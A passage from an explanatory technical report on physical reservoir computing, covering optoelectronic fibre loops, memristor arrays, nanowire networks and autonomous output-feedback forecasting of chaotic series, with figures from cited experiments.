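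On NARMA10, a standard test of memory, Paquot and colleagues' loop did about as well as a device that only stored recent inputs and passed them unchanged to the readout would. The target is a series in which each value depends on the previous ten values and on the product of the latest input and the input nine steps earlier. The loop's squared error was 0.168, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. A simulated reservoir of the same size scored 0.15, and the storage-only device would score about 0.16. Paquot and colleagues got their best result with the modulator operating almost linearly, so on this task the loop seems to have served mainly as a store of past inputs. Larger loops have done much better than storage alone would. *Efficient Reservoir Computing using Field Programmable Gate Array and Electro-optic Modulation* (2021) lists a 400-node loop with a root error of 0.142,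 which corresponds to a squared error of 0.02.

The best gain was generally a little below the point where the loop starts to oscillate on its own. The electronic circuit worked best at a feedback strength of about 0.8 and failed as the strength approached 1, where the circuit's resting state becomes unstable. Larger and colleagues found the same in simulations and experiments. The simulated vortices showed this pattern too, near the onset of shedding. The attenuator in Paquot and colleagues' machine could raise the gain to 4.2, far into the range where the loop oscillates or becomes chaotic without any input.

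### The work that electronics does

In most of these experiments, the light did only the middle part of the computation. A computer multiplied the input by the mask, and a waveform generator turned the result into a voltage. A digitiser or fast oscilloscope then recorded the output, and a program calculated the weights and the weighted sum afterwards. Paquot and colleagues and Larger and colleagues both worked this way. The figure of a million words a second is based only on the time the signal spends in the loop, and leaves out the ear model, the masking and the readout.

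Researchers in Brussels used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, to perform some of these steps in real time. In *Online Training of an Opto-Electronic Reservoir Computer Applied to Real-Time Channel Equalisation* (2016), the FPGA implements both the input layer and the readout of a loop with 1.6 kilometres of fibre. Antonik and colleagues used an FPGA to mask the input, sample the states and compute the weighted sum during each round. This also let them feed the output back into the loop. A separate computer still trained the weights.

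They explain that they did not weight the light with analogue parts because small errors would change the output too much. Some weights are positive and others negative, so the output is often a small difference between large sums. If the positive terms add up to 50 and the negative terms to −49.9, the output is 0.1, and an error of 1% in the positive terms changes it by 0.5. A digital chip applies the weights precisely enough to avoid this, but it has to measure the light first.

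The delay can also be electronic. Morozko, Watad and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Optimization of an Optoelectronic Reservoir Computer with Digital Delayed Feedback*, replaced the fibre with a digital delay and tuned the machine's settings on the hardware. A digital buffer is more compact than a spool of fibre, but it stores numbers and so loses the phase of the light.

Part of the same group then tried to put the delay on a chip. In *Optoelectronic Reservoir Computing with an On-Chip True-Time-Delay Element*, Murad, Watad and Karabchevsky (2026) wound 1.76 metres of silicon nitride waveguide into eight spirals, which delay light by a calculated 11.63 nanoseconds. Their loop had 50 nodes of 20.48 nanoseconds each, for a total delay of about a microsecond. The chip supplied about 1% of that, a little more than half the length of one node, and a digital filter supplied most of the rest.

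The spirals also made the light about 200 times weaker. The gain fell to 0.0223, compared with about 1 in earlier optoelectronic reservoirs. According to Murad and colleagues' equation, a small change in one state can then alter the state one lap later by at most 3.5% as much, and the state after that by about a thousandth as much. The machine still sorted 24 sine and square waves without a mistake, predicted the next value of the Mackey–Glass series with a normalised error of 0.0082 in its best trial, and misidentified the speaker in about 9% of recordings from nine people.

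Murad and colleagues take this as proof that a loop can compute usefully at very low gain. A simpler reading is that these tasks need little memory from the loop, and that the mask, the modulator and the readout did most of the computing. Tanaka and colleagues mention an optoelectronic set-up that could still perform learning tasks without feedback, provided the element responded slowly enough to link neighbouring slots. Testing the spiral chip with the feedback cut would show how much the loop contributed.

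### Nodes in separate places

Virtual nodes save components, but reading them in real time requires dividing a brief response into many slots and timing and sampling each one quickly and precisely. Chen, Iguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dynamics reservoir computing for high-speed hardware-efficient neuromorphic processing*, avoided this in an experiment with magnetic waves in a crystal. They sent the response through several filters at once, each passing a narrow band of frequencies, and used the strength of each band as a node. On the same recorded responses, with 140 nodes for each method, the frequency bands scored 3.48 on a parity test, compared with 1.96 for time slots. The two were almost equal on a simpler relative of the NARMA10 test. The parity result suggests that time slots can miss information that the medium contains, although light in a fibre loop may behave differently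 from these waves.

In a spatial photonic reservoir, the nodes are different places that hold light at the same moment. They can be points on a chip, joined by waveguides, or spots in a light field such as speckle, the grainy pattern of bright and dark spots that laser light makes when it scatters. The main advantage is speed, because a spatial reservoir updates all its nodes together. In a loop, doubling the number of nodes doubles the time each input takes unless the slots get shorter. The drawback is that the chip needs a path for every connection, and the readout needs a detector for every node it uses. For this reason, a single element with delayed feedback greatly simplifies the hardware, as Soriano explains in *Reservoir Computing Speeds Up*, a 2017 commentary on the million-word machine.

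The Japanese telecommunications company NTT used silica waveguides to build a spatial reservoir with 512 nodes, more than 30 times as many as earlier photonic chips had. The chip performs over 20 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second for each wavelength of light. NTT tested it on handwritten digits, among other tasks. As with the loops, a digital circuit weights the output.

Light passes through a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, and photons hardly interact with one another, so it is harder to build memory into a chip than into a long fibre. *Scalable Memory Sharing in Photonic Quantum Memristors for Reservoir Computing* (Lim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of interferometers whose settings depend on the light they have already received. Detectors would measure part of the light at each interferometer, and a controller would use recent measurements from that interferometer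 and a neighbour to set how much light it lets through next. In simulations with nine of these elements, the network sorted pictures of clothing into three classes better when neighbours shared measurements. No one has built the network. Light would leave the chip almost at once, so the record of past inputs would be in the measurements and the control system.

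## How do memristor arrays and nanowire networks compute?

In a memristor, a voltage pushes atoms out of place, and the time they take to return serves as memory. A typical memristor is a film of metal oxide, some tens of nanometres thick, between two metal electrodes. The film is missing some oxygen atoms, and the gaps, called oxygen vacancies, behave like charged particles. Current flows more easily where there are many of them. A voltage pulse makes the vacancies drift through the film, which raises its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. After the pulse, the vacancies gradually diffuse back and the conductance falls.

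Data storage requires memristors that hold their conductance for years. Reservoirs, whose memory has to fade, require devices that relax within seconds or less.

### One device and four pulses

A model of tungsten-oxide memristors describes the device by a single number w, between 0 and 1, which measures how far current can flow through vacancy-rich material:

dw/dt = λ sinh(ηV) − w/τ

V is the voltage, λ and η are constants of the material, and τ is the relaxation time. The first term describes the drift, which grows almost exponentially with voltage because of the hyperbolic sine, sinh. With a typical η of 8 per volt, a pulse of 1.5 volts changes w about 1,300 times as fast as a pulse of 0.6 volts. Engineers can therefore write with the higher voltage and measure the conductance with the lower one, hardly disturbing it. The second term describes the relaxation. Without a voltage, w decays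 to e^(−t/τ) of its starting value after a time t.

To feed a string of bits into the device, an engineer divides time into equal slots and sends a pulse in a slot for a 1 and nothing for a 0. Suppose, for illustration, that half of w relaxes away in each slot, and that a pulse then moves w 40% of the way from its current value to 1. The second assumption stands in for saturation, since a film that already conducts well has less room to improve. The rules are

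no pulse: w → 0.5w

pulse: w → 0.5w + 0.4(1 − 0.5w)

Starting from 0, the input 1011 takes the device's conductance through 0.40, 0.20, 0.46 and 0.54. The other inputs with three pulses leave it at different values: 0111 gives 0.56, 1101 gives 0.48 and 1110 gives 0.28. A later gap lowers the final conductance more because fewer pulses follow to raise it again. A single measurement after the fourth slot therefore depends on when the pulses came as well as how many there were. In this example, all 16 possible inputs end in different states.

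The inputs 0111 and 1111 leave the device in states only 0.011 apart, while 0000 and 1000 leave it 0.05 apart, although each pair differs only in the first slot. Later pulses push the device towards saturation and obscure the effect of the first.

Saturation also supplies nonlinearity. Over two slots, the input 10 gives 0.20 and 01 gives 0.40. If the effects added, 11 would give 0.60, but it gives 0.52. This shortfall of 0.08 occurs only when both pulses are present, like the product term in the water tank. With several devices that relax at different rates, a weighted sum can isolate this term and solve XOR.

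### Arrays of separate devices

In 2017, a group at the University of Michigan built a reservoir from tungsten-oxide memristors with a relaxation time of about 50 milliseconds. The devices sat in a crossbar, a 32 × 32 grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. The group first tested it on small black-and-white pictures of the ten digits, each five rows high and four pixels wide. They fed each row to one memristor over four time slots, with a pulse for every white pixel, so a picture needed five memristors. The readout had 50 weights, compared with 200 for one that worked directly on the 20 pixels. It identified all ten digits correctly in ten tests.

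A test of the effect of order used a distorted 2 and a distorted 3 that had the same number of white pixels in every row and differed only in the arrangement of the pixels in the last two rows. The memristors for those rows ended in clearly different states for the two digits, and the readout identified both without further training.

The main test used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each trimmed image had 22 rows of 20 pixels. A row of 20 pixels has about a million possible patterns, far too many to tell apart from one memristor's conductance, so the group cut each row into four pieces of five pixels, with 32 possible patterns each. This required 88 memristors, one per piece. The group sent each piece through at two speeds. At the faster speed, the conductance relaxes little between pulses, so its final value mostly reflects how many pulses arrived. At the slower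 speed, the latest pulses count for more. After training on 14,000 images, the system correctly identified 88.1% of 2,000 new ones, compared with 85.6% at a single speed.

That is about the accuracy of a single-layer network that reads every pixel, which earlier work had put at 88%. The pixel network has 7,850 trained parameters and the memristor readout only 1,760 weights, so the memristors compressed the images without losing much that a linear readout could use. In simulation, the group compared the memristors with an ordinary interpolation formula that shrinks the images by the same amount. The memristors did much better with a very small readout, but the advantage disappeared as the readout grew. Images are also an odd test for a reservoir, because they must first be converted into time series.

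A second experiment used a naturally time-varying signal. Ninety memristors received a random input, and the readout had to reproduce a series in which each value depends on the current input and on the product of the previous two values. The error on new data was 0.0031, where always answering zero would give an error of 1. When the group replaced the memristors with 90 random multiples of the current input, the error rose to 0.17. They attribute the difference to the memristors' nonlinearity, but the substitute also lacked memory, so the comparison can't separate the effects of nonlinearity and memory.

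The devices in this array did not influence one another. The group sent pulses to one memristor at a time while grounding the other wires, avoided neighbouring devices, and erased every memristor to its starting state after each image. In a reservoir's state equation, every coefficient aᵢⱼ between two different nodes would be zero. The readout, which ran as software on a computer, was the first step that combined the states. Integrated information theory, discussed later, addresses whether such a set of devices can form one causal whole.

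Moon, Ma and colleagues (2019) continued this work in the same laboratory with *Temporal data classification and forecasting using a memristor-based reservoir computing system*. They used virtual nodes linked by the device's slow relaxation, so the links join states of one memristor, not different memristors. The system identified 99.2% of spoken digits.

*Dynamic memristor-based reservoir computing for high-efficiency temporal signal processing* (2021), by Zhong, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a reservoir made from a single memristor. The device, made of titanium oxide and tantalum oxide, relaxes in about 400 microseconds. The group used a mask, as in a fibre loop, with slots of 120 microseconds. Only about a quarter of the device's response relaxes away in one slot, so each slot affects the next. Zhong and colleagues call the system "parallel" because its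 readout combines the responses to many masks, but they ran the masks one after another on the same device.

The speech task used 40 masks of ten slots each, which gives 400 states. The memristor misidentified 0.4% of the words in this task, a spoken-digit test also used for fibre loops. The loop of Paquot and colleagues had the same error rate.

The same number of states can come from a few long masks or many short ones. Ten masks of four slots worked best for distinguishing sine waves from square waves with 40 states. With a single mask of 40 slots, the conductance changes so much during one input value that the device can reach its upper or lower limit and lose the trace of the previous value. One-slot masks avoid this, but each can only be −1 or 1, so most of the 40 states are duplicates.

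Zhong and colleagues also predicted the next value of the Hénon map. With 100 states, their reservoir had a normalized root-mean-square error of 0.046, about half the 0.091 of a simulated reservoir twice the size. The comparison is hard to interpret because their description of the task includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which no predictor can foresee. The map's values have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so this noise alone should keep the normalized error near 0.07 or above. The two reservoirs may not have been tested on equally noisy series.

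### Driving memristors with light

In *All-Optically Controlled Memristive Reservoir Computing Capable of Bipolar and Parallel Coding*, Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) replaced the voltage pulses with light in a 16 × 16 crossbar of zinc-oxide memristors. After a short exposure to ultraviolet light, blue light ionises oxygen vacancies in the zinc oxide and raises the conductance, while red light neutralises them and lowers it. The current drifts back when either light is turned off.

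Light changes the current in most light-driven memristors in only one direction, so a 0 has to be darkness. In this array a 0 can be a red pulse, so the states include both increases and decreases in current. Hu and colleagues tested the array on 20 four-letter words, with each letter drawn on a grid of three by three pixels. Each memristor received the same pixel position from all four letters in turn, so a word required nine memristors and took four seconds. They measured the devices' responses to the 16 possible four-bit inputs, built 1,000 training words and 1,000 test words from the measurements, and trained the readout in software. Accuracy was about 93% with both colours and 76% with blue light alone. The readout confused LOCK and LUCK 5% of the time with both colours and 48% with blue alone. In predicting the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air currents, the array had a root error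 of 0.12 with both colours and 0.31 with one.

These memristors also work separately. In a crossbar, current can take unintended paths through neighbouring devices, which would mix their signals. The zinc-oxide devices conduct much better in one direction than in the other, which blocks most of those paths. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage.

Two signals can still interact inside one device. Four blue pulses alone raised the current by about 0.13 billionths of an ampere, and four red pulses alone lowered it by 0.16. Together they raised it by about 0.02, whereas adding their separate effects would have given a fall of 0.03. Hu and colleagues used this interaction to combine a picture of a face, coded in blue, with a fingerprint, coded in red. With ten faces and ten fingerprints, the readout identified the pair correctly 90.5% of the time from 512 states. Processing the two pictures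 on separate sets of memristors gave 91% but required 1,024 states.

In all of these experiments, the readout ran on a conventional computer. Memristors can also serve as the readout, because a conductance that stays fixed can act as a weight. *Dual‐Mode Nanoporous SiO2 Memristors with Coexisting Volatile and Nonvolatile Dynamics* describes a silica device with a short-term and a long-term mode, so the same kind of memristor can be used in both the reservoir and the readout. Its reservoir still takes images four pixels at a time, as in the Michigan group's first test.

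### Networks whose junctions affect one another

The Michigan group suggested that later arrays might exploit the detours that designers normally suppress. Self-organised networks do this on a large scale. Researchers scatter nanowires or metal particles over a surface without designing the wiring, and a memristive junction forms wherever two of them touch or nearly touch. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) reviews both nanowire and particle networks.

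The nanowires are usually silver with a thin insulating coat. Where two wires cross, a strong electric field drives silver ions through the coating to the other wire, where they turn back into metal and form a filament across the gap. A junction's conductance can change in multiples of 2e²/h, the smallest unit in which a channel a few atoms wide can conduct. This is good evidence that the filaments are that thin. When the voltage stops, surface tension and small electrochemical forces dissolve the filament, so the junction's memory lasts from milliseconds to seconds.

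In films of tin particles, the gaps between particles are empty, and electrons cross them by tunnelling. The electric field from an applied voltage moves surface atoms into small mounds that narrow the gaps. Tunnelling depends exponentially on gap width, so even a small mound greatly raises the conductance. The mounds flatten within microseconds once the voltage is removed. Caravelli and colleagues have so far found no evidence that ions take part.

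A nanowire network differs from an array mainly in how the voltage spreads. Suppose two equal junctions are in series with 1 volt across the pair, so each receives half a volt. If a filament makes the first junction ten times as conductive, its voltage falls to 0.09 volts and the second junction's rises to 0.91. The second junction is then much more likely to form a filament too.

Junctions in parallel have the opposite effect on each other. If two equal junctions in parallel are connected in series with a resistor of half the resistance of either one, and 1 volt is again applied across the whole circuit, each junction first receives half a volt. If one then becomes ten times as conductive, the extra current through the resistor lowers the voltage across both junctions to about 0.15 volts, and the other junction is unlikely to form a filament. These effects favour chains of filaments that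 join into a few conducting paths.

Two equations describe a whole network. The first is Kirchhoff's current law, by which the currents into any wire without an electrode must sum to zero:

Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) = 0

Vᵢ is the voltage of wire i, and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the junction between wires i and j. The second gives the change in each junction's internal state gᵢⱼ, which sets Gᵢⱼ:

dgᵢⱼ/dt = F(gᵢⱼ, Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

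F corresponds to drift and relaxation in the single device. Each junction responds only to its own voltage, but the first equation couples all the voltages, so a change in one junction can alter the voltage on others far away. A simulation solves the first equation for the voltages, uses the second to update every junction, and repeats.

In a simulated echo state network, the node states change but the connections are fixed. In a memristive network, the conductances of the connections also change and form part of the state. Caravelli and colleagues therefore argue that the standard equations of reservoir computing do not describe these networks. The training method still works because it needs only measurements from a system whose response to input fades.

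Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic (2025), in *Dynamic Reservoir Computing with Physical Neuromorphic Networks*, simulated such networks. In one run, they applied half a volt for four seconds to one wire in a 100-wire network. Conductance first grew along short branches, then a complete path formed between the input and the ground, followed by further parallel paths. After the pulse, the paths gradually faded.

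Xu and colleagues' most useful result is that networks with an intermediate number of junctions produced the most varied outputs. They sent ten signals into networks of 100 wires. With 261 junctions, most outputs closely resembled the nearest inputs, so the network added little. With 4,950 junctions, which connect every wire to every other, all the outputs were almost the same sum of the inputs. The outputs were most varied with 1,517 junctions. The voltage has to reach distant junctions for the signals to mix, but if it spreads evenly, no junction receives enough to switch. In networks of 500 wires driven by a chaotic signal, only about 15% of the junctions in the densest network had enough voltage to change at any given time, compared with 65% or more in the two sparser ones. The next section covers what happened when these networks ran on their own predictions.

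Laboratory networks have solved many of the usual tasks. *Spoken Digit Classification by In-Materio Reservoir Computing With Neuromorphic Atomic Switch Networks* reports an experiment with silver iodide junctions, and Caravelli and colleagues list others on handwritten digits, time series and Braille. Separate memristors solve similar tasks, so these results do not show what coupling the junctions adds. A direct test would compare a network with the same junctions wired separately, using the same number of measurements for both.

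The number of measurements is a serious limit, because a network can contain millions of wires but has only a few electrodes. In simulations, though, networks with few electrodes performed almost as well as they would have with every wire measured. This may be because the voltages all depend on one another, so each electrode carries some information about distant junctions.

### Avalanches

When one junction switches, it can trigger others, so the total conductance of a network changes in bursts, called avalanches. In tin-particle networks, recordings of these bursts look similar over 2,400 seconds and over 2.4 seconds, and large bursts are rarer than small ones but not exceptional. Such patterns are typical of a system at a critical point between two kinds of behaviour. The networks begin near a critical point because their makers stop adding particles just before connected groups span the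 surface.

Recordings of neurons show similar statistics, and some neuroscientists hypothesise that brains process information best near such a point. Caravelli and colleagues suggest that the networks could be used to test this idea. Simulations by Goto and colleagues give reason for caution, because their vortex flow computed best just short of its transition. In a memristive network, a rising voltage can cause an abrupt jump from low to high conductance. In models, small differences between states grow near this jump. If the models are right, a network near the jump could lose the echo state property.

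### Variation and drift

No two memristors are exactly alike, and this can help a reservoir. Identical devices that receive the same pulses would reach identical states, so the extra devices would add nothing to the readout. The Michigan group sent the same signal to groups of memristors, and the error generally fell as the groups grew from one device to nine, because the small differences between devices gave the regression more distinct states to combine. Zhong and colleagues object that this variation is fixed once the devices are made, while a mask can be adjusted for each task.

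Variation between runs of the same device reduces accuracy, because the readout learned its weights from earlier responses. In the four-pulse example, a random error of 1% of the full range would be enough to confuse 0111 with 1111. The Michigan system reached 91.1% accuracy on handwritten digits in simulation but 88.1% in the laboratory, and the group attributes the gap to this kind of variation. The review *Nonlinearity in Memristors for Neuromorphic Dynamic Systems* also recommends low variation between runs and a relaxation time that suits the input.

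Devices can also change slowly over weeks or months. Engineers call this drift too, but it is unrelated to the drift of vacancies during a pulse. Large changes require retraining the readout. Hu and colleagues found their memristors' responses almost unchanged after nine months. Resetting a device before each input, as the Michigan group did, clears its memory of previous inputs but can't undo a lasting change in the material.

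Filament networks vary more, because each filament forms and breaks partly at random. They can also change permanently. A large current can heat a nanowire until it breaks, and silver may then bridge the gap with a new junction. The new junction behaves much like the others, but the voltages throughout the network settle into a different pattern. Caravelli and colleagues compare this to the growth of a new synapse and see it as a basis for long-term memory. The same change can make a reservoir's trained readout weights wrong.

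## Can a physical reservoir keep itself active without input?

Activity in most physical reservoirs dies out soon after the input stops, and engineers usually want it to. Some media oscillate on their own for as long as they have power. Others can stay active if a trained readout feeds its output back into them, and the autonomous forecasts described below depend on this feedback.

### Activity that dies away

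The conductance of a memristor relaxes after each pulse. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memristive Physical Reservoir Computing*, count this relaxation among the main reasons why the devices suit reservoirs, because it supplies the fading memory. A network of memristors also goes quiet without input. Xu and colleagues summarise their simulated nanowire networks in one equation:

x(t+Δt) = M(t) W u(t)

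Here x is the list of wire voltages, u is the input, and W determines how strongly each input reaches each wire. M(t) stands for the combined effect of all the junctions and of Kirchhoff's law. If u is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever M(t) contains. The voltages vanish at once because the input signal is the network's only power supply, and the filaments then dissolve over the following milliseconds or seconds.

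A fibre loop has an energy supply separate from its input, because its amplifier runs whether or not a signal arrives. In their experiments on output feedback, Antonik and colleagues usually set the loop's gain a little below 1. At a gain of 0.95, a small signal loses 5% of its strength on each round trip. After about 90 round trips, or 0.7 milliseconds with the shorter fibre, it has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size, roughly the level of the noise. When the team switched the input off, they recorded only noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.002, compared with 0.2 for the states in normal operation.

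A physical reservoir can keep a lasting record of its input without staying active. When the pumps stop, the dye in the dragonfly-wing chip stays where it is, but nothing further happens to it. The same is true of memristors that hold their conductance for years. *High-speed time-series prediction using compact memristor circuits with adjustable dynamics* (2026) describes a reservoir made from such memristors, which needs a negative offset to make the devices lose their stored state. Left alone, they would keep a trace of the last input but show no further activity.

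### Activity that the medium generates

Vortices breaking away behind a cylinder in a steady flow are an example of self-oscillation, which Maksymov (2024) describes in *Physical Reservoir Computing Enabled by Solitary Waves* as periodic motion powered by a source with no period of its own.

A laser works in the same way. A source of energy, such as an electric current, enables a material to amplify light, and mirrors send the light back through it. If 20% of the light escapes on each round trip, the material must amplify the light by a factor of 1.25 to make up the loss, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the power is too low for this, any light between the mirrors dies away. If the power is higher, a stray flicker grows on every pass until the light drains energy from the material as fast as the supply replaces it. The amplification then falls back to 1.25 and the beam becomes steady. The activity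 of the single sine node with a gain of 1.2 also grew from a small start and settled where the flattening of the sine cancelled the gain.

Optoelectronic loops such as that of Paquot and colleagues can do this too at high gain.

### Why an ordinary reservoir has to avoid its own rhythm

A medium that oscillates by itself usually lacks the echo state property, because its starting state sets the phase of its oscillation. A readout trained at one phase then fails at another, as with the shedding vortices. *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) uses the Thirumalai–Mountain metric to assess how quickly the starting state stops affecting simulated memristive networks. The metric compares the time average of each element with the average over all elements.

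A strong input can solve this problem by pulling the rhythm into step with itself, much as a strong input removed the effect of the starting state in Jaeger's example. An engineer can also reset the medium before each input, as in the simulations of the gas bubble. A rhythm is harmless if the detector cannot register it. For example, the light wave in a telecommunications laser oscillates almost 200 trillion times a second with an arbitrary phase, but a photodiode measures only the brightness. The laser can therefore oscillate by itself and still serve as a node, as long as its brightness returns to the same level after a disturbance.

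Unlike these methods, output feedback gives an ordinary reservoir useful activity after the signal stops. The medium itself can still keep the echo state property required for training, as in Jaeger's melody network.

### Closing the loop with light and a chip

Antonik, Haelterman and Massar knew of no earlier experiment in which a reservoir computer ran on its own output, although there were many simulations of this. They used the fibre loops described earlier, with 100 nodes for the simpler tasks and 600 for the harder ones.

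The researchers first drove the loop with a known series, the teacher signal. A computer then calculated the readout weights that best predicted the next value of the series and loaded them onto the FPGA, the chip that masked the input and computed the output.

The calculation took far longer than the loop could retain its state. So the team drove the loop with the teacher signal again, for 128 steps, to bring it back to the right kind of activity. At that point the FPGA stopped sending the teacher signal and sent the readout's own last output instead. If the input u(n) in the loop's equation is replaced by y(n−1), the result is

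xᵢ(n+1) = sin( a xᵢ₋₁(n) + b Mᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ(n−1) )

Every term on the right now depends only on past states of the reservoir. The first term is the light returning through the fibre, which links each node only to its neighbour. The second is the output computed by the chip, which links each node to all the others. Node j acts on node i with strength b Mᵢ wⱼ, where wⱼ is a trained weight. In a driven reservoir the weights only combine the states into an output, but here they also affect how strongly the nodes act on each other. This feedback is why the loop can sustain a signal that the light alone, with a gain below 1, would lose.

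The autonomous run therefore depended on the digital chip at every step to measure the light, compute the output and send the masked result back into the loop as a voltage. By the time the chip had computed an output, the first 23 nodes of the next round had already gone by. The team set the mask to zero for those nodes, so the output reached them only indirectly, through the light from other nodes. The next section discusses whether such a loop counts as closed when a chip selects the next input.

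### Sine waves and repeating patterns

The easiest task was to produce a sine wave, sin(νn), after training on 1,000 steps of it. With every random mask the team used, the 100-node loop generated all frequencies from ν = 0.08, where one cycle lasts about 79 steps, to ν = π, where the wave alternates between two values. At 7.93 microseconds per step, this range is about 1.5 to 63 kilohertz. Slower waves worked only with some masks, because the reservoir's memory covers too short a piece of a slow wave to continue it.

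Antonik, Hermans and colleagues (2020), in *Random pattern and frequency generation using a photonic reservoir computer*, point out that the generated frequency is never exactly the one requested, so the output gradually drifts out of phase with the target. They therefore compared frequencies instead of individual values. For ν = 0.1 the frequency error was 0.000075. Nothing in the loop corrects the phase once the teacher signal is removed. The phase of the whole machine is free, which would spoil an ordinary reservoir, and the 128 steps before the autonomous run set it.

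The second task was a repeating pattern of L random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Unlike a sine wave, such a pattern follows no rule from one value to the next, so the machine has to store it. The team tested lengths from 10 to 16, with 20 patterns and 5 masks for each length, and each run lasted 10,000 steps. A run succeeded if the mean squared error stayed below 0.001.

The loop accurately reproduced patterns of up to 12 numbers. At 13 the error increased, though the output was still fairly good. From 14 upwards the loop stayed active but settled into a different repeating pattern that only roughly resembled the target.

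The team also ran the machine for several hours, or about a billion steps, on patterns of 10, 11 and 12 numbers, and the output stayed stable throughout. They observed this on an oscilloscope, which would show the pattern breaking down or changing but could miss a small error. The result is still strong evidence that the feedback corrects disturbances, because noise entered the loop at every step and its effects would otherwise have accumulated.

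### What noise costs

In a simulation without noise, a reservoir with 51 nodes generated patterns of up to 51 numbers. The number of nodes sets this limit. When a pattern of length L drives a noiseless reservoir, the nodes soon repeat the same L sets of states. For each set, the weighted sum must equal the next number in the pattern. That gives L equations for N weights, one per node, which can normally be solved exactly as long as L is no larger than N.

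In the real loop, each node returns to a similar value on every repetition but never to quite the same one. The signal was about a hundred times as strong as the noise, a ratio of roughly 40 decibels. This sounds small, and similar loops had coped with it on ordinary tasks. Output feedback is less forgiving. If the noise in each node is independent and has a standard deviation σ, the noise in the output is

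σ √( Σᵢ wᵢ² )

With σ = 0.002, the square root must stay below about 16 to keep the typical error under 0.032, the limit set by a squared error of 0.001. This counts only the noise added in a single step, which the feedback then sends round the loop again. A long pattern restricts the weights the regression can use, and it may need large ones to pick out small differences between states. Large weights amplify the noise. With 12 numbers and 100 nodes, many exact solutions exist without noise, and the regression can find one with small weights that also damps errors.

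When the team added the measured level of noise to a simulation of the 100-node loop, the longest workable pattern was 13 numbers, close to the experimental result. Comparing this with the noiseless reservoir's 51 understates the loss from noise, because the noisy reservoir had almost twice as many nodes.

Antonik and colleagues repeated the simulation at other noise levels, with a theoretical maximum pattern length of 100 numbers. They counted a length as workable only if the model succeeded on all ten test patterns. At a noise level of 10⁻³ the longest workable length was 10 numbers, and at 10⁻⁸ the model performed as well as one without noise. They estimate that quieter components could lower the noise to 10⁻⁴ and double the pattern length, and that a design in which light circulates without an amplifier might reach 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. But according to the 2018 paper, the signal-to-noise ratio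 is unlikely to rise much above 60 decibels, which for signals of this size means a noise level of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Replacing one noisy part would not help much, because the amplifier, the photodiodes and the digital-to-analogue converter contribute about equally to the noise. The machine also cannot average the noise away over many steps, because it must produce an output at each step.

Jaeger had found that adding a little noise during training made his network's melody stable. The fibre loop's training data already contained noise, because the regression used states recorded from the real machine. This may partly explain why the short patterns were so stable. Jaeger could turn off his noise for the autonomous run, but the fibre loop's noise continued.

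### Chaotic series

A chaotic series is a harder test because the loop must keep producing output that never repeats. The team trained the 600-node loop on 1,500 steps of the Mackey–Glass series and then let it run. In the best example, the output followed the true series for 435 steps, or about 21 milliseconds, before the error crossed the limit.

That figure is far from typical. In 50 consecutive runs with the same weights and settings, the average was 63.7 steps, with a standard deviation of 65.2. A few runs lasted around 400 steps, but most failed much earlier.

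Any forecast of a chaotic series must eventually fail, since small errors grow on average as e^(λn) over n steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For this series λ is about 0.006 per step, so an error grows tenfold in about 380 steps. An initial error of 0.002 would take about 460 steps to reach 0.032. The best run lasted nearly that long, but the average run was about a seventh as long, so the chaos of the series alone can't explain most of the failures. The loop also generated new errors throughout the run.

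The output continued to resemble the true series after diverging from it. After 10,000 steps it still had the same sort of irregular oscillations, and its frequency spectrum closely matched that of the true series. Its Lyapunov exponent was about 0.01, somewhat too high, possibly because of the noise. Antonik and colleagues conclude that the machine emulates a noisy Mackey–Glass system, and that the number of correct steps is therefore a poor measure of its quality. The long run is more informative about self-sustained activity, because it shows that the loop stayed active and did not settle into a simple rhythm.

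They found the same with the Lorenz system, whose state circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular intervals. After 3,000 steps of training, the best run stayed correct for 122 steps, including two switches. The average over 50 runs was 46 steps. The team then let the loop run for 95,000 steps and recorded, as a string of about 2,400 zeros and ones, which centre the output was circling. By standard tests of randomness, the string was nearly as irregular as one from the Lorenz equations, with 6.6 bits of entropy per byte against 7.1. Both strings are only about 300 bytes long, too short for these tests to be precise, but the result rules out a simple oscillation.

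### Forecasts by memristors, nanowires and water

Most forecasts reported for physical reservoirs are not autonomous runs. Maksymov distinguishes two modes. In the predictive mode, the reservoir receives the true value at every step and forecasts the next one, so an error at one step does not enter the next input. In the generative mode, it receives its own previous output instead. He notes that this mode has been difficult to achieve with physical reservoirs.

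Michigan Engineering's *new quick learning neural network powered by memristors* (2017) reports that Wei Lu, whose Michigan group had built its first memristor reservoir, expected such a system to be able to generate an output "even if the input stopped". Moon and colleagues demonstrated this two years later with tungsten-oxide memristors that forecast a chaotic series autonomously. Their readout ran in software, so a conventional computer calculated each forecast before it became the next input. The fibre loop and these memristors show that a physical reservoir can continue a chaotic series without outside input, though both had digital hardware in the feedback loop.

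More recent memristor experiments have often stayed in the predictive mode. Donald, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable platform enabling reservoir computing with nanoporous oxide memristors*, built a niobium oxide film on a layer of platinum full of random pores. They applied the three variables of the Lorenz system as voltages, one after another, and measured the current at three electrodes. A program predicted the next stretch of the series from a recent stretch of voltages and currents, then moved forward along the true series and repeated the process. They call this an open loop because the forecast never becomes an input. *Energy-efficient time series processing in real-time with fluidic iontronic memristor circuits* (2026) forecasts the Mackey–Glass series one step ahead with a simulated circuit of 15 memristors, whose conductance depends on ions in a fluid. The true series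 also drives this circuit throughout.

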